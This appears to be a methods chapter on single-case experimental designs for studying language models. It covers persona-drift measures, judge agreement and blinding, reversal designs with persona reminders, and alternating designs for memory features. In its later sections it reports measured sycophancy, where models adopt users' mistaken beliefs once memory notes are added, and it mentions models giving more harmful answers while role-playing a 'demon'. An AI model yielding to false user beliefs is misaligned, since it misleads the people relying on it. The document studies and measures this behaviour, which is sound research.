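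Embedding distance avoids the need for a rubric. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked a model playing a persona three questions before a conversation began, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" They repeated the questions during the conversation, in separate calls that left it untouched. If E(A₀) is the vector of a baseline answer and E(Aₜ) that of the answer at turn t, then

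drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is 0 when they point the same way and can reach 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Luo and Laban used this to test a new way of labeling the conversation history, which showed each of two models which messages were its own. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the average distance fell by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. The size of this drop is hard to judge because the scale has no behavioral unit, but a separate check was easier to interpret. Human annotators found that one model had adopted its partner's role at some point in 82% of the conversations they checked with the ordinary labels, and in none with the new ones.

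The distance has no direction either, so a tutor that becomes chattier and one that becomes stiffer can move equally far from the baseline. The three questions also ask for self-descriptions, which *Stable Personas* found hardly change. Luo and Laban took the probe answers at temperature zero. Wang points out that lowering the temperature can change the average score, whereas averaging several replies does not, so a probe at temperature zero may not measure what users get.

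### Reading the model's internal state

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used them to measure how close a model is to its usual assistant character. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per character, and also answered as its ordinary self. The axis is the average activation vector of the ordinary assistant minus the average of the characters:

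v = ā(assistant) − ā(characters).

The reading for a new reply is its average activation vector projected onto v. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant state.

Lu and colleagues also showed that the axis affects behavior. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

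They then ran 100 chats of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. Coding and writing chats stayed in the assistant range, while therapy and philosophy chats drifted well away from it. This happened in all three models tested and with all three simulated users.

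The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reading moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said. If so, a probe may largely determine the reading that follows it, because the probe is then the latest message. A question about feelings could pull a model away from its assistant manner whatever came before. To see what the history adds, researchers would have to compare readings from the same probe across phases.

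A low reading does not necessarily mean bad behavior. In a further test, Lu and colleagues had a model play a character in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The reading from the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

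### When two measures disagree

Lu and colleagues found that coding chats were stable, but Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. These results need not conflict, because short simulated chats differ from long real ones. Model choice can't fully explain the difference, since both groups tested Qwen 3 32B, and Ding and colleagues found drift in all 57 of its sessions, averaging 0.47 on their 3-point scale.

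The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues read the model's activations while it answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask it something personal. A model could act like an ordinary assistant while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question differently than it would in a fresh chat.

Ding and colleagues tested the connection between the activation reading and the judged behavior by pushing Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis after a coding session. The activation reading recovered, but the behavior score fell by 0.24. They intervened at only one layer, so another intervention might restore the behavior. Still, if the two measures tracked the same property, restoring one should have moved the other in the same direction.

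This is a problem of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what the researcher says it does. Both groups call their outcome persona drift, but evidence from one group's measure is not automatically evidence about what the other group measured. A single-case report should therefore name what it measured, such as "formality of answers to a homework question", rather than claim that "the persona changed". A second measure of a different kind helps, because a broader claim is more plausible if the judge scores and the slang count both change every time the researcher changes the condition. If only the count changes, the result supports only a claim about slang. The researcher has to choose the main measure in advance to avoid the temptation to report whichever one changed.

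### Checking that scorers agree

If two scorers give the same reply different scores, a change on the graph may reflect who did the scoring. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which they agree, but they can agree often by chance when a behavior is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each scorer assigned labels at random but kept the same overall rates.

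For *SPASM*, two people labeled 200 conversations according to whether one model had adopted its partner's role. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.72. These invented counts reproduce both figures:

| | Scorer 2: yes | Scorer 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1: yes | 27 | 8 |
| Scorer 1: no | 8 | 157 |

The two raters agree on 27 + 157 = 184 of the 200 conversations, so observed agreement is pₒ = 0.92. Each says yes to 35 conversations, or 17.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.175² + 0.825² = 0.711, and κ = (0.92 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.72. If the behavior were rarer, with both raters saying yes to 2 conversations, both saying no to 182, and each alone saying yes to 8, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would fall to 0.16. A baseline in which the tutor almost never uses slang would have this problem, so researchers should check agreement in each phase as well as overall.

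For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences among the items, as opposed to differences among scorers and other error. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the ICC was 0.899 for a single judge model. Averaging four judges raises it to

4 × 0.899 / (1 + 3 × 0.899) = 0.973,

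which matches the figure reported there. Averaging can't remove a bias that all four judges share.

An ICC depends on how much the items differ, so it does not carry over from one study to another. Judges find it easier to rank a mixture of strong and weak personas than 20 similar replies from one tutor. In *Stable Personas*, the ICC fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The judges may have become less consistent, but the strong personas had also faded toward the weak ones, leaving smaller differences to detect. The ICC also depends on the chat format. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports 0.87 for scripted chats and 0.72 for unscripted ones.

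Small samples misled Ding and colleagues about DeepSeek V3, and they can also make judges seem to disagree. With five replies per context from Claude Haiku 4.5, one judge gave a gap of 0.80 and the other gave −0.20. With 125 replies per context, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82, but the researchers had also fixed a fault that cut off one judge's output.

Judge models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Stable Personas* compared its judges with five psychologists on 20 texts and found that the two groups' average scores agreed closely (ICC 0.95, though the interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99). Those texts were single narratives about a workday, so the comparison does not show that the judges were still accurate 18 turns into a conversation.

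### Hiding the condition from the judge

A judge that knows which replies came after the reminder may score them more favorably. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the intervention prompts, system messages and reasoning before judge models scored the chats. They ran nine simulated users through three versions of a 12-turn chat: one with periodic "grounding" prompts, one with a single safety instruction, and one with neither. The judges scored how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 compared with no intervention.

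They then checked whether the remaining text revealed the condition. A classifier identified the right version for 55.6% of the 27 chats, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, so they call the study prompt-masked rather than fully blinded. Some leakage is unavoidable if an intervention works, because the change in the replies is a clue to the condition. Leakage becomes a problem when the judge can recognize the condition from something irrelevant to the outcome, such as a phrase the model keeps repeating from the reminder. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, hid model names and cost per token from its judges, but acknowledges that writing style remained visible.

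The judge should not see earlier scores either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judgments made with and without information about revisions, attempts and previous scores, and concludes that prior scores compromise a judge's independence. In the tutor experiment, the judge should therefore receive one probe and one reply at a time, in random order, without the phase, the date or the preceding chat.

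### Keeping the judge the same

Changing the judge halfway through would be a history threat, because the scores could shift even if the model being studied didn't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made scores more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Moving from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. A judge like that would make a tutor look stable even if its behavior was changing. The new version still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, so anyone reading only the explanations would have missed the fault.

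Text has an advantage over live observation because the researcher can store all the replies and score them at the end with one fixed version of the judge. If the researcher needs scores during the experiment, for example to decide whether the baseline is stable enough to move on, they have to score replies as they arrive and can rescore everything later.

For ongoing scoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-scored items. Because these items never change, a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In a test that switched the judge from one Gemini version to another, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

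It can't detect a different failure that *PromptOps* (2026) describes, in which the judge stays the same but agrees less with people because the conversations have changed. A judge checked on formal replies may misread the slang that appears in phase B. People have to score some replies from every phase to catch this.

### Probes that change the conversation

*MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a software package for experiments on language models, lets researchers start a new conversation for each probe, which keeps earlier probes out of the context. But this also removes the history the researcher wants to study.

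Running a probe in a fork that is later discarded keeps the conversation's history and leaves the original unchanged, provided that the two are separate. If a chatbot saves memories from every chat in an account, a probe in a second chat can still affect the first through those memories. The researcher should switch off saving for probe chats or compare the memory before and after each probe.

When forks are impossible, experimenters can score ordinary replies or ask a few probes at the same rate in every phase. The probes can still have effects that accumulate, but an equal rate prevents one phase from being probed more often than another. To roughly estimate how much the probes matter, experimenters can run some similar conversations without them and score only the ordinary replies.

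### What to record

Duan and colleagues complain that studies often leave out how they created the context and how earlier context might have affected the answers. In a single-case experiment, a missing detail can make an effect impossible to interpret, because any unrecorded change might have coincided with the start of a phase. A log for the tutor should contain at least the following at every measurement point:

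| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Position | Date, time, session, turn and phase |
| Model | Full version name, provider and any version identifier returned with the reply |
| System prompt | Complete text, including changes since the last point |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, random seed if available, and number of replies |
| Context | Exact text sent to the model, including any summary of older messages |
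| Memory | Contents before and after the session, and which notes the model received |
| Tools | Available tools, their versions, the calls made and the results returned |
| Measurement | Probe wording, every raw reply, judge version, judge prompt and scores |

Users of a consumer chatbot can't see some of these items. They should mark those as unknown and save what they can see: the app version, the model name on the screen, the settings page and the list of stored memories.

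## Reversal designs, worked on persona drift

A reversal design introduces a condition, withdraws it and introduces it again, usually in the order ABAB. The textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research Designs* illustrates it with Hall and colleagues' study of a pupil called Robbie. He spent little class time studying during the baseline, more when the teacher rewarded studying with attention, less when the attention stopped, and more again when it resumed.

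A persona reminder is easy to test in the same way, because software can add it to a conversation and then leave it out. Suppose the formal tutor has started answering some questions out of persona, for instance in slang, and its operator wants to know whether a reminder would help. In the A phases the tutor gets no reminder. In the B phases the software inserts a sentence about the tutor's role before every reply. The researcher divides the conversation into 24 blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the researcher puts ten probes to the tutor on forks, with or without the reminder according to the phase, and then discards the forks. The outcome is the number of answers out of persona, so a lower count is better. These counts are invented:

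| Phase | Reminder | Blocks | Out-of-persona answers in each block | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | No | 1–6 | 5, 7, 6, 8, 6, 7 | 6.5 |
| B1 | Yes | 7–11 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 3 | 3.4 |
| A2 | No | 12–18 | 5, 6, 7, 6, 7, 6, 8 | 6.4 |
| B2 | Yes | 19–24 | 3, 4, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.8 |

### What each phase predicts

The researcher predicts from A1 that, without a reminder, the tutor would keep giving six or seven out-of-persona answers per block. The mean drops by 3.1 in B1. The experiment is still an AB design at this point, so the drop could have many causes.

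B1 also supports the prediction that the count would stay near 3 if nothing changed again. A2 tests both predictions. When the researcher stops the reminder, the mean rises by 3.0, almost exactly to its old level. This is evidence that the count would have stayed at about 6.5 without the reminder, and that the low counts in B1 depended on it. When the reminder returns in B2, the mean drops by 3.6, which replicates the effect.

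Other explanations for the drop in B1 make different predictions about the later phases:

| Explanation for the drop in B1 | Prediction for A2 | Prediction for B2 |
|---|---|---|
| The reminder works while the tutor receives it | Back up to about 6.5 | Down again |
| The provider updated the model around block 7 | Stays near 3.4 | Stays near 3.4 |
| The tutor was settling into its role anyway | Stays low or falls further | Stays low or falls further |
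| The student happened to pick an easy topic in blocks 7 to 11 | Back up to about 6.5 | Stays up |

The easy topic shows why researchers usually add a second B phase. An ABA experiment would have produced the same result whether the cause was the reminder or a temporary event that ended at about the same time as the first B phase. To explain the ABAB result, another cause would have to start at block 7, stop at block 12 and start again at block 19.

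The most likely alternative explanation for the pattern is something else the researcher changes along with the reminder. If the student talks about homework in the B phases and about feelings in the A phases, the topic could produce the whole pattern, since Lu and colleagues found much more drift in therapy-like chats than in coding chats. Adding a message might also change the answers, whatever the message says. The researcher should therefore keep the topics similar across phases and insert a neutral sentence of the same length as the reminder in the A phases.

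In the invented counts, the tutor did not return to its old level at once in A2. The first two blocks average 5.5 and the last five average 6.8. This may be noise, or the reminder's effect may have taken a while to fade. The counts in A1 were also rising by about 0.26 per block, which makes the drop in B1 more convincing. But if the rise had continued, A2 would have averaged about 9.5, so either the rise was noise or the drift had leveled off.

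Drift may plausibly level off, since Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it settled at a stable level in several open models and that simple reminders reduced it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, however, models without reminders were still losing their persona when the conversations ended. In a case like that, the right comparison for A2 is A1's trend line extended to those later blocks, rather than A1's average.

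A reader of the graph would probably call this a clear effect. The likelihood of getting such a result by chance depends partly on how the researcher chose when to switch.

### Text from phase B stays in the context

The main difficulty with a reversal is carryover. Robbie still remembered his teacher's attention after it stopped. Similarly, when the researcher stops the tutor's reminder, the old reminders may still be in the context. The context also contains five blocks of formal replies that the tutor wrote under the reminders' influence, and the tutor may keep imitating them.

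Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how often a model's behavior persists from one reply to the next. They added the probability that a behavior recurs after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and six sets of questions, and was highest for refusals. On one set, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% after any other reply, for a sum of 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The sum for false answers was only about 1.12.

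These figures may overstate carryover, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and similar questions may draw similar replies even without carryover. The effect shrank when they shuffled the questions, but that is consistent with both carryover and question similarity.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's earlier reply clearly caused an error. A user asked for code that used one method of grouping data, and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its earlier code into the new code, which caused a bug. When Huang and colleagues removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

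Carryover can also hide the effect of a persona prompt. In Fraile Navarro's study of the agent Paul, the software supplied the persona at the start of a session and then dropped it. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions that began with a conversation rich in persona details, but all 10 sessions that began with one automated check failed in some way. The two openings differed in both content and type, so the study can't show which difference mattered. A researcher who had tested only the rich conversations would have concluded that removing the persona prompt has no effect.

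Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that carryover reinforces itself. Each reply contains guesses about what the user wants. These stay in the context and the model builds on them in later replies, so the user's current message matters less and less. Yao offers no measurements, but a reversal design could test the account. If it is right, withdrawing a condition while leaving its text in the context should often fail to restore the baseline.

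### Stopping the reminder, deleting it, or going back

"Withdrawing the reminder" can mean several things, and they test different claims:

| What the researcher does after B1 | What stays in the tutor's context | What a count near 6.5 would support |
|---|---|---|
| Stops sending the reminder | The old reminders and the replies written under them | The tutor needs continuing reminders to stay in persona |
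| Deletes the reminders and the replies they shaped | The student's messages and everything before block 7 | The improvement depended on the deleted text |
| Returns to a fork from the end of A1 | Only the conversation before the first reminder | Without any reminders, the tutor would have stayed at its old level |

Stopping is the most realistic option, because it is what an operator would do, but it is also the most vulnerable to carryover. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) shows how large carryover can be. A simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the pressure. Shnaidman tested 14 combinations of seven open models and two question sets, checking whether each model's answers returned to their original pattern.

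Telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure met a strict test of recovery in only 2 of the 14 combinations. Having the user admit the mistake also worked in 2, and asking the model to check its own answer worked in 3. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it worked in all 14. On the harder questions, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.09 before the pressure, 0.92 under it and 0.75 after the instruction to ignore it. Some combinations did reverse well, such as Qwen2.5-7B on the other set of questions, which went from 0.10 to 0.93 and back to 0.11.

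Deletion unsurprisingly works, since it leaves the model with almost the same text it would have had without the pressure. Shnaidman's more useful result comes from deleting the pressure step by step in five combinations with large effects. With the full history, the wrong answer had an excess probability of 0.46. Removing the strongest message lowered this to 0.41, and removing the medium one as well lowered it to 0.28. It reached zero only when no pressure was left. These are small models, and Shnaidman could not separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's own replies. Still, a researcher who deletes the reminders but leaves some of the replies they shaped is unlikely to see a full reversal.

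Deleting earlier text can itself change a model's replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, its new replies became about 25% shorter, even though the summaries were often good enough to maintain quality. If the tutor experiment measured answer length, that edit alone could be mistaken for an effect of withdrawing the reminder. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting earlier replies raised the accuracy of six video models by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The deletion also moved the remaining text to new positions in the context, so the researchers ran a second test in which they hid the replies from the model and kept everything else in its original position. For the tutor, a simpler check would be to make the same kind of deletion in a stretch of A1, where there were no reminders, and see whether the count changes.

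Going back to a fork removes carryover within the conversation and directly tests the prediction from A1 by showing what happens without a reminder. It is no longer a withdrawal, though, because the tutor on that fork has never had a reminder. Going back can also reveal a model update. If the tutor scored 6.5 at the end of A1 and the same fork scores 3 a week later, the reminder did not cause the change.

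The researcher can use forks to measure carryover before stopping the reminder. At the end of each block in B1, the researcher could run the probes on one set of forks with the reminder and another set without it. If the forks without it score 6 or 7, there is little carryover, and A2 should return to baseline quickly. If both sets score about 3, the earlier text is already enough to keep the tutor in persona, and stopping the reminder will not produce a reversal soon.

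### Reminders that last one reply

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* provides the closest large-scale evidence, from 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with ADHD and also served as judges. When judging, they did not see the persona's instructions. Scores were out of 54, and a falling score meant that the persona was fading.

The six conditions differed in what the software inserted and when. In two, it inserted a prompt after turns 8, 16 and 24. In three, it inserted one whenever the score had moved far enough from its level at turn 4. The sixth had no prompts.

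| Inserted prompt | Timing | Mean score at turn 4 | Mean score at turn 28 | Decline after turn 8 slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
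| Instruction about the behaviors that had changed | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of prompt slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Timing the prompts by the score had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The 87% is impressive but hard to interpret, because a separate model wrote those instructions after seeing the student's scores on the same 18 items that the judges used. The student may therefore have learned to display what those items measure without playing the persona better in other ways, a possibility the researchers raise.

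For a reversal design, how the prompts were delivered matters more than how they ranked. Each prompt was in the student's context for only one reply, and the software then left it out of the transcript, so the prompts switched on and off within a conversation. With the fixed schedule, the seven scored blocks follow the order AABABAB, where B is a block that began with a prompt.

Scores fell more over intervals without a prompt than over intervals with one. When the prompt was a short reminder, they fell by an average of 4.77 points without it and 0.55 with it. When the prompt was the full description, they fell by 5.19 points without it and rose by 0.82 with it. A reversal design should produce this pattern if the prompt helps briefly and then wears off. Each scored block held two of the student's replies and the prompt applied to only one, so the immediate effect on a single reply may have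 been larger.

The researchers warn that position in the conversation could explain part of the difference. Prompts always came in the second, fourth and sixth intervals, so the intervals without a prompt include the first, when the persona fades fastest whether or not the conversation has prompts. Conversations without prompts lost about 8 points in that interval. If conversations with the short reminder lost as much, their two later intervals without a prompt had an average loss of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.77 across all three. That is closer to the 0.55 points lost with a prompt, but a difference remains.

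An additional experiment helps because it compares both conditions at the same position. The researchers ran 200 more conversations with each kind of prompt, inserting it after every scored block from turn 8 to turn 24. At turn 24, these new conversations had received a prompt in the latest block, while those on the original schedule had not. The new conversations scored 3.43 points higher with the short reminder and 4.59 points higher with the full description, and neither 95% interval included zero. But they had also received an extra prompt earlier and came from separate runs, and the gap was larger at turn 24 than at any other measured point.

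This is good evidence that a prompt's effect is mostly short-lived, but it falls short of a single-case experiment. The first phase has only two scores and each later phase has one, which is too few to show a level or a trend. The results are also averages over hundreds of conversations, so they could hide some conversations where the scores closely tracked the switches and others where they didn't. A researcher could adapt the method by giving one of the one-reply prompts before every reply in a B phase and collecting at least five scores before switching.

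### Do models follow a reversal at all?

A slow return to baseline could also reflect a general tendency of models to stick with what worked before. Psychologists study this tendency in people by changing which choice they reward. Behavior analysts call the relation between a choice and its consequences a contingency.

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors. On every trial, the model chose to play against either Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, one of them, say Sam, was the better choice, with a 70% chance of a win, 15% of a tie and 15% of a loss. For the next 40 trials, the two opponents' odds were swapped. In some runs, the prompt included a rule that fitted the first half, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers ran the models with and without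 extended reasoning.

With the rule, all four models adapted slowly to the new odds. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted better. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied by model. The rule was a sentence in the prompt, much like a persona reminder, and it kept influencing the models' choices after the results had contradicted it.

Models can also be rigid without a rule. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing coins each time. The odds changed repeatedly without warning, and every prompt listed all earlier choices and results. After a reversal, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 stayed with the old planet for an average of 7 to 11 trials, compared with about 3 for people.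 DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 20 to 27. No set of odds lasted more than 16 trials, so the DeepSeek figures must include trials after another change, but they still indicate that the model rarely switched. It changed planets after about 4% of its losses, compared with about half for people.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a game in which players learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. Then all the correct answers flip at once. A player who works out that they have all flipped can correct all four answers without relearning each one. Larger models did this in a greater share of sessions than smaller ones.

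In these games, the models had to discover from wins and losses that the odds had changed, whereas stopping a persona reminder directly changes the text a model receives. The games didn't test persona reminders, but they do show that some models adjust much faster than others. A researcher should run a few trial conversations to find out how quickly a particular model adjusts before deciding how long A2 needs to be.

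### Reading a failed reversal

Suppose the counts in A2 had been 3, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3 after the reminder stopped. The mean would be 3.1, with no sign of a return to baseline. *Single-Subject Research Designs* offers two explanations for a pupil who keeps studying after the teacher's attention stops. The attention may have had a lasting effect, or it may never have been the cause, for instance because the pupil's parents had started rewarding good grades at the same time. For a language model, it is useful to distinguish two kinds of lasting effect. Carryover in the conversation ends when the researcher removes the text that caused it, while a more lasting change survives that removal, for example in notes the agent has saved to memory.

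If the researcher saved a complete copy at the end of A1, including any stored memory, two tests can tell these explanations apart. The researcher first continues several copies from that point to block 18, using the same student messages but no reminder. If these copies also drop to about 3, the reminder was probably not needed for the improvement, and the student's messages or a model update could have caused it. If the copies stay near 6.5, the reminder had an effect that lasted after it was removed.

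In that case, the researcher makes a fork at the end of A2, removes everything in the conversation since block 7, and keeps the current memory. A count near 6.5 points to carryover in the conversation, while a count near 3 points to the memory. Removing only the text of B1 is not enough, because the tutor may have imitated its B1 replies in A2, and those imitations could keep it in persona on their own.

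A failed reversal can also look like a full recovery if the researcher scores only the tone of the conversation. After Paul's failures, Fraile Navarro had the user contradict the agent, and in 13 of 37 affected sessions it went back to chatting normally as Paul. In a further experiment, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona prompt throughout. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring categories after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

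A researcher usually can't make these copies with a consumer chatbot. Extending A2 may still help, because a slow rise in the count would suggest that the reminder's effect was fading. If the count stays at 3, bringing the reminder back will be inconclusive, because the count has little room to improve. The experiment then provides no more evidence than an AB design, and the researcher should report it as one.

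## Alternating conditions session by session, worked on memory features

A persona reminder stays in the conversation, so a reversal design needs phases long enough to show whether the reminder's effect fades. A memory feature that adds notes from past sessions to each new chat is easier to turn off. A researcher can supply the notes in one session and leave them out of the next, and nothing from the first chat remains in the second.

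An alternating-treatments design takes advantage of this. The researcher switches between conditions quickly, often session by session, in a random or balanced order, and compares sessions across conditions. This design suits the question of whether a memory feature makes an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to yield to the user's mistaken beliefs.

### Choosing the order

A fixed order such as ABABAB is risky because something else may follow the same rhythm. If the session without memory is always in the morning and the session with memory is always in the afternoon, the time of day changes whenever the memory does. Manolov, Tanious and Onghena, in *Quantitative Techniques and Graphical Representations for Interpreting Results from Alternating Treatment Design*, describe three ways to randomize the order. With five sessions per condition, the methods allow different numbers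 of orders:

| Method | Rule | Example | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete randomization | Any order of five As and five Bs | AAABBBBBAA | 252 |
| Restricted randomization | No condition more than twice in a row | AABABBABBA | 84 |
| Block randomization | One A and one B in every pair, in random order | AB-BA-BA-AB-BA | 32 |

Complete randomization can produce AAAAABBBBB, which is only an AB design. The other two methods never run the same condition more than twice in a row. Block randomization also pairs each session with memory with a session without memory from about the same time. Either condition can come first in each pair, so k pairs have 2ᵏ possible orders. Manolov and colleagues cite advice to collect at least five measurements per condition. They also cite two reviews in which only 51% and 59% of alternating-treatments studies had randomized the order.

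With block randomization, the design is equivalent to an N-of-1 trial with several randomly ordered pairs of treatment periods. One ranking of medical evidence puts such trials at its highest level for judging whether a treatment works for an individual. N-of-1 trials and single-case experiments in psychology differ mainly in how often researchers measure outcomes. According to Daza, an N-of-1 trial typically uses one outcome per treatment period, while a single-case experiment uses several per phase.

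### When fast switching beats long phases

Fast switching works if the researcher can turn the condition on and off immediately and if one session does not affect the next. It then protects well against history threats, which are outside events that could be mistaken for an effect of the condition. Over 24 sessions, an ABAB experiment changes conditions only three times, so a few badly timed events could look like an effect. If the sessions are instead grouped into twelve pairs, with the order of conditions randomized within each pair, the condition changes at least twelve times, and outside events would have to match the random sequence to produce the same pattern.

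Suppose the provider updates the model after the sixth pair, and the new version makes two more mistakes per session with or without memory. Both scores in every later pair rise by two, so the difference between them stays the same. A slow trend mostly cancels out in the same way. But if the new version also responds differently to the saved notes, the average difference will mix two effects. Plotting the differences in order may reveal this.

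Long phases are better when an effect takes time to build up or wear off. If a user starts to trust the assistant more only after ten uninterrupted sessions with memory, switching every session would hide that change. Medical researchers often have to leave gaps between treatments so that the effect of one wears off before the next begins. In the sleep trial that Daza and colleagues ran on themselves, two nights of recovery followed each test night. With a memory feature, the researcher can prevent this carryover much faster by restoring a saved copy of the notes.

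### Three switches behind "memory on"

The "memory on" condition combines three things a researcher can change separately: whether the system writes new notes to its store, whether it retrieves notes from the store and puts them in the context, and which notes the store contains.

| Writing | Retrieval | What happens in the session |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The model uses old notes, and the session adds new ones |
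| On | Off | The model answers without notes, but the session still changes the store |
| Off | On | The model uses old notes, and the store stays as it was |
| Off | Off | The model answers without notes and leaves none behind |

If an app has a single memory setting, turning it off may move the user from the first row to the last. A difference between those rows could come from the notes the model received, the notes it saved earlier in the experiment, or both. To test whether saved notes change the answers, the researcher should keep writing off throughout and alternate only retrieval, comparing the last two rows.

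The contents of a memory store matter because retrieval from an empty store changes nothing, and two full stores can have different effects. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a memory system called Mem0. In one, Mem0 had saved that the user was a busy mother who thought it was fine to delay changing a diaper if the baby wasn't crying. With that note, the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one on a question about diaper changing. In another, the note recorded a belief in making uncomfortable sacrifices to keep a partner happy, but the model still gave the right answer to a question about a woman who disliked her boyfriend's heavy metal shows.

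### Why the store has to stay frozen

If the system keeps saving memories while retrieval alternates between on and off, each session can change what later sessions retrieve. Suppose the assistant corrects the user's mistake in a session without retrieval, and the system saves a note about it. The next session with retrieval then includes the correction, so the assistant is less likely to yield. This carryover between sessions shrinks the measured effect of memory.

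This effect could be large. In one of Bensal and colleagues' tests, a simulated user either resisted the assistant's correction to the end or eventually accepted it. Mem0 saved notes from the chat, and GPT-5.2 then answered a moral question. Of the questions GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any context, it adopted the user's original view on 42.1% when the user had resisted and 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

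With the app's single setting, only the sessions with memory add to the store, so the memory condition changes as the experiment proceeds. By the tenth such session, the store may contain notes from the researcher's questions in the previous nine. The researcher then cannot separate the effect of the original notes from the effect of the new ones.

Turning off writing to memory may not keep the store fixed, because some stores change between sessions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MemoryBank changes the strength of its memories as time passes, A-Mem links new notes to related old ones, and LightMem consolidates its notes offline. The safest approach is to save a complete copy of the store, including links and weights, and restore it before every session. Users of a consumer chatbot can usually only compare the visible list of memories before and after each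 session and delete anything new, so hidden changes go undetected.

Freezing the memory store also means the experiment shows only how the notes saved by a certain date affect the answers, not how months of further notes would change the assistant. A multiple-baseline design is more suitable for agents that write lasting memories.

### What group benchmarks have found

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare memory conditions across hundreds of simulated users. The benchmark in *Recalling Too Well*, called MIST, has 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday moral choices. For each one, Bensal and colleagues had one model play a user with a plausible mistaken belief and another play an assistant who corrected it, for up to four turns each. The model being tested then answered the question with no context, after the full chat, or with notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the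 chat. The outcome was

sycophancy rate = (questions answered correctly without context, then with the user's mistaken option) / (questions answered correctly without context).

On the moral questions, where the right answer is the one most people in an earlier survey would have endorsed, notes raised the rate in every model:

| Model | Full chat | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
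| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
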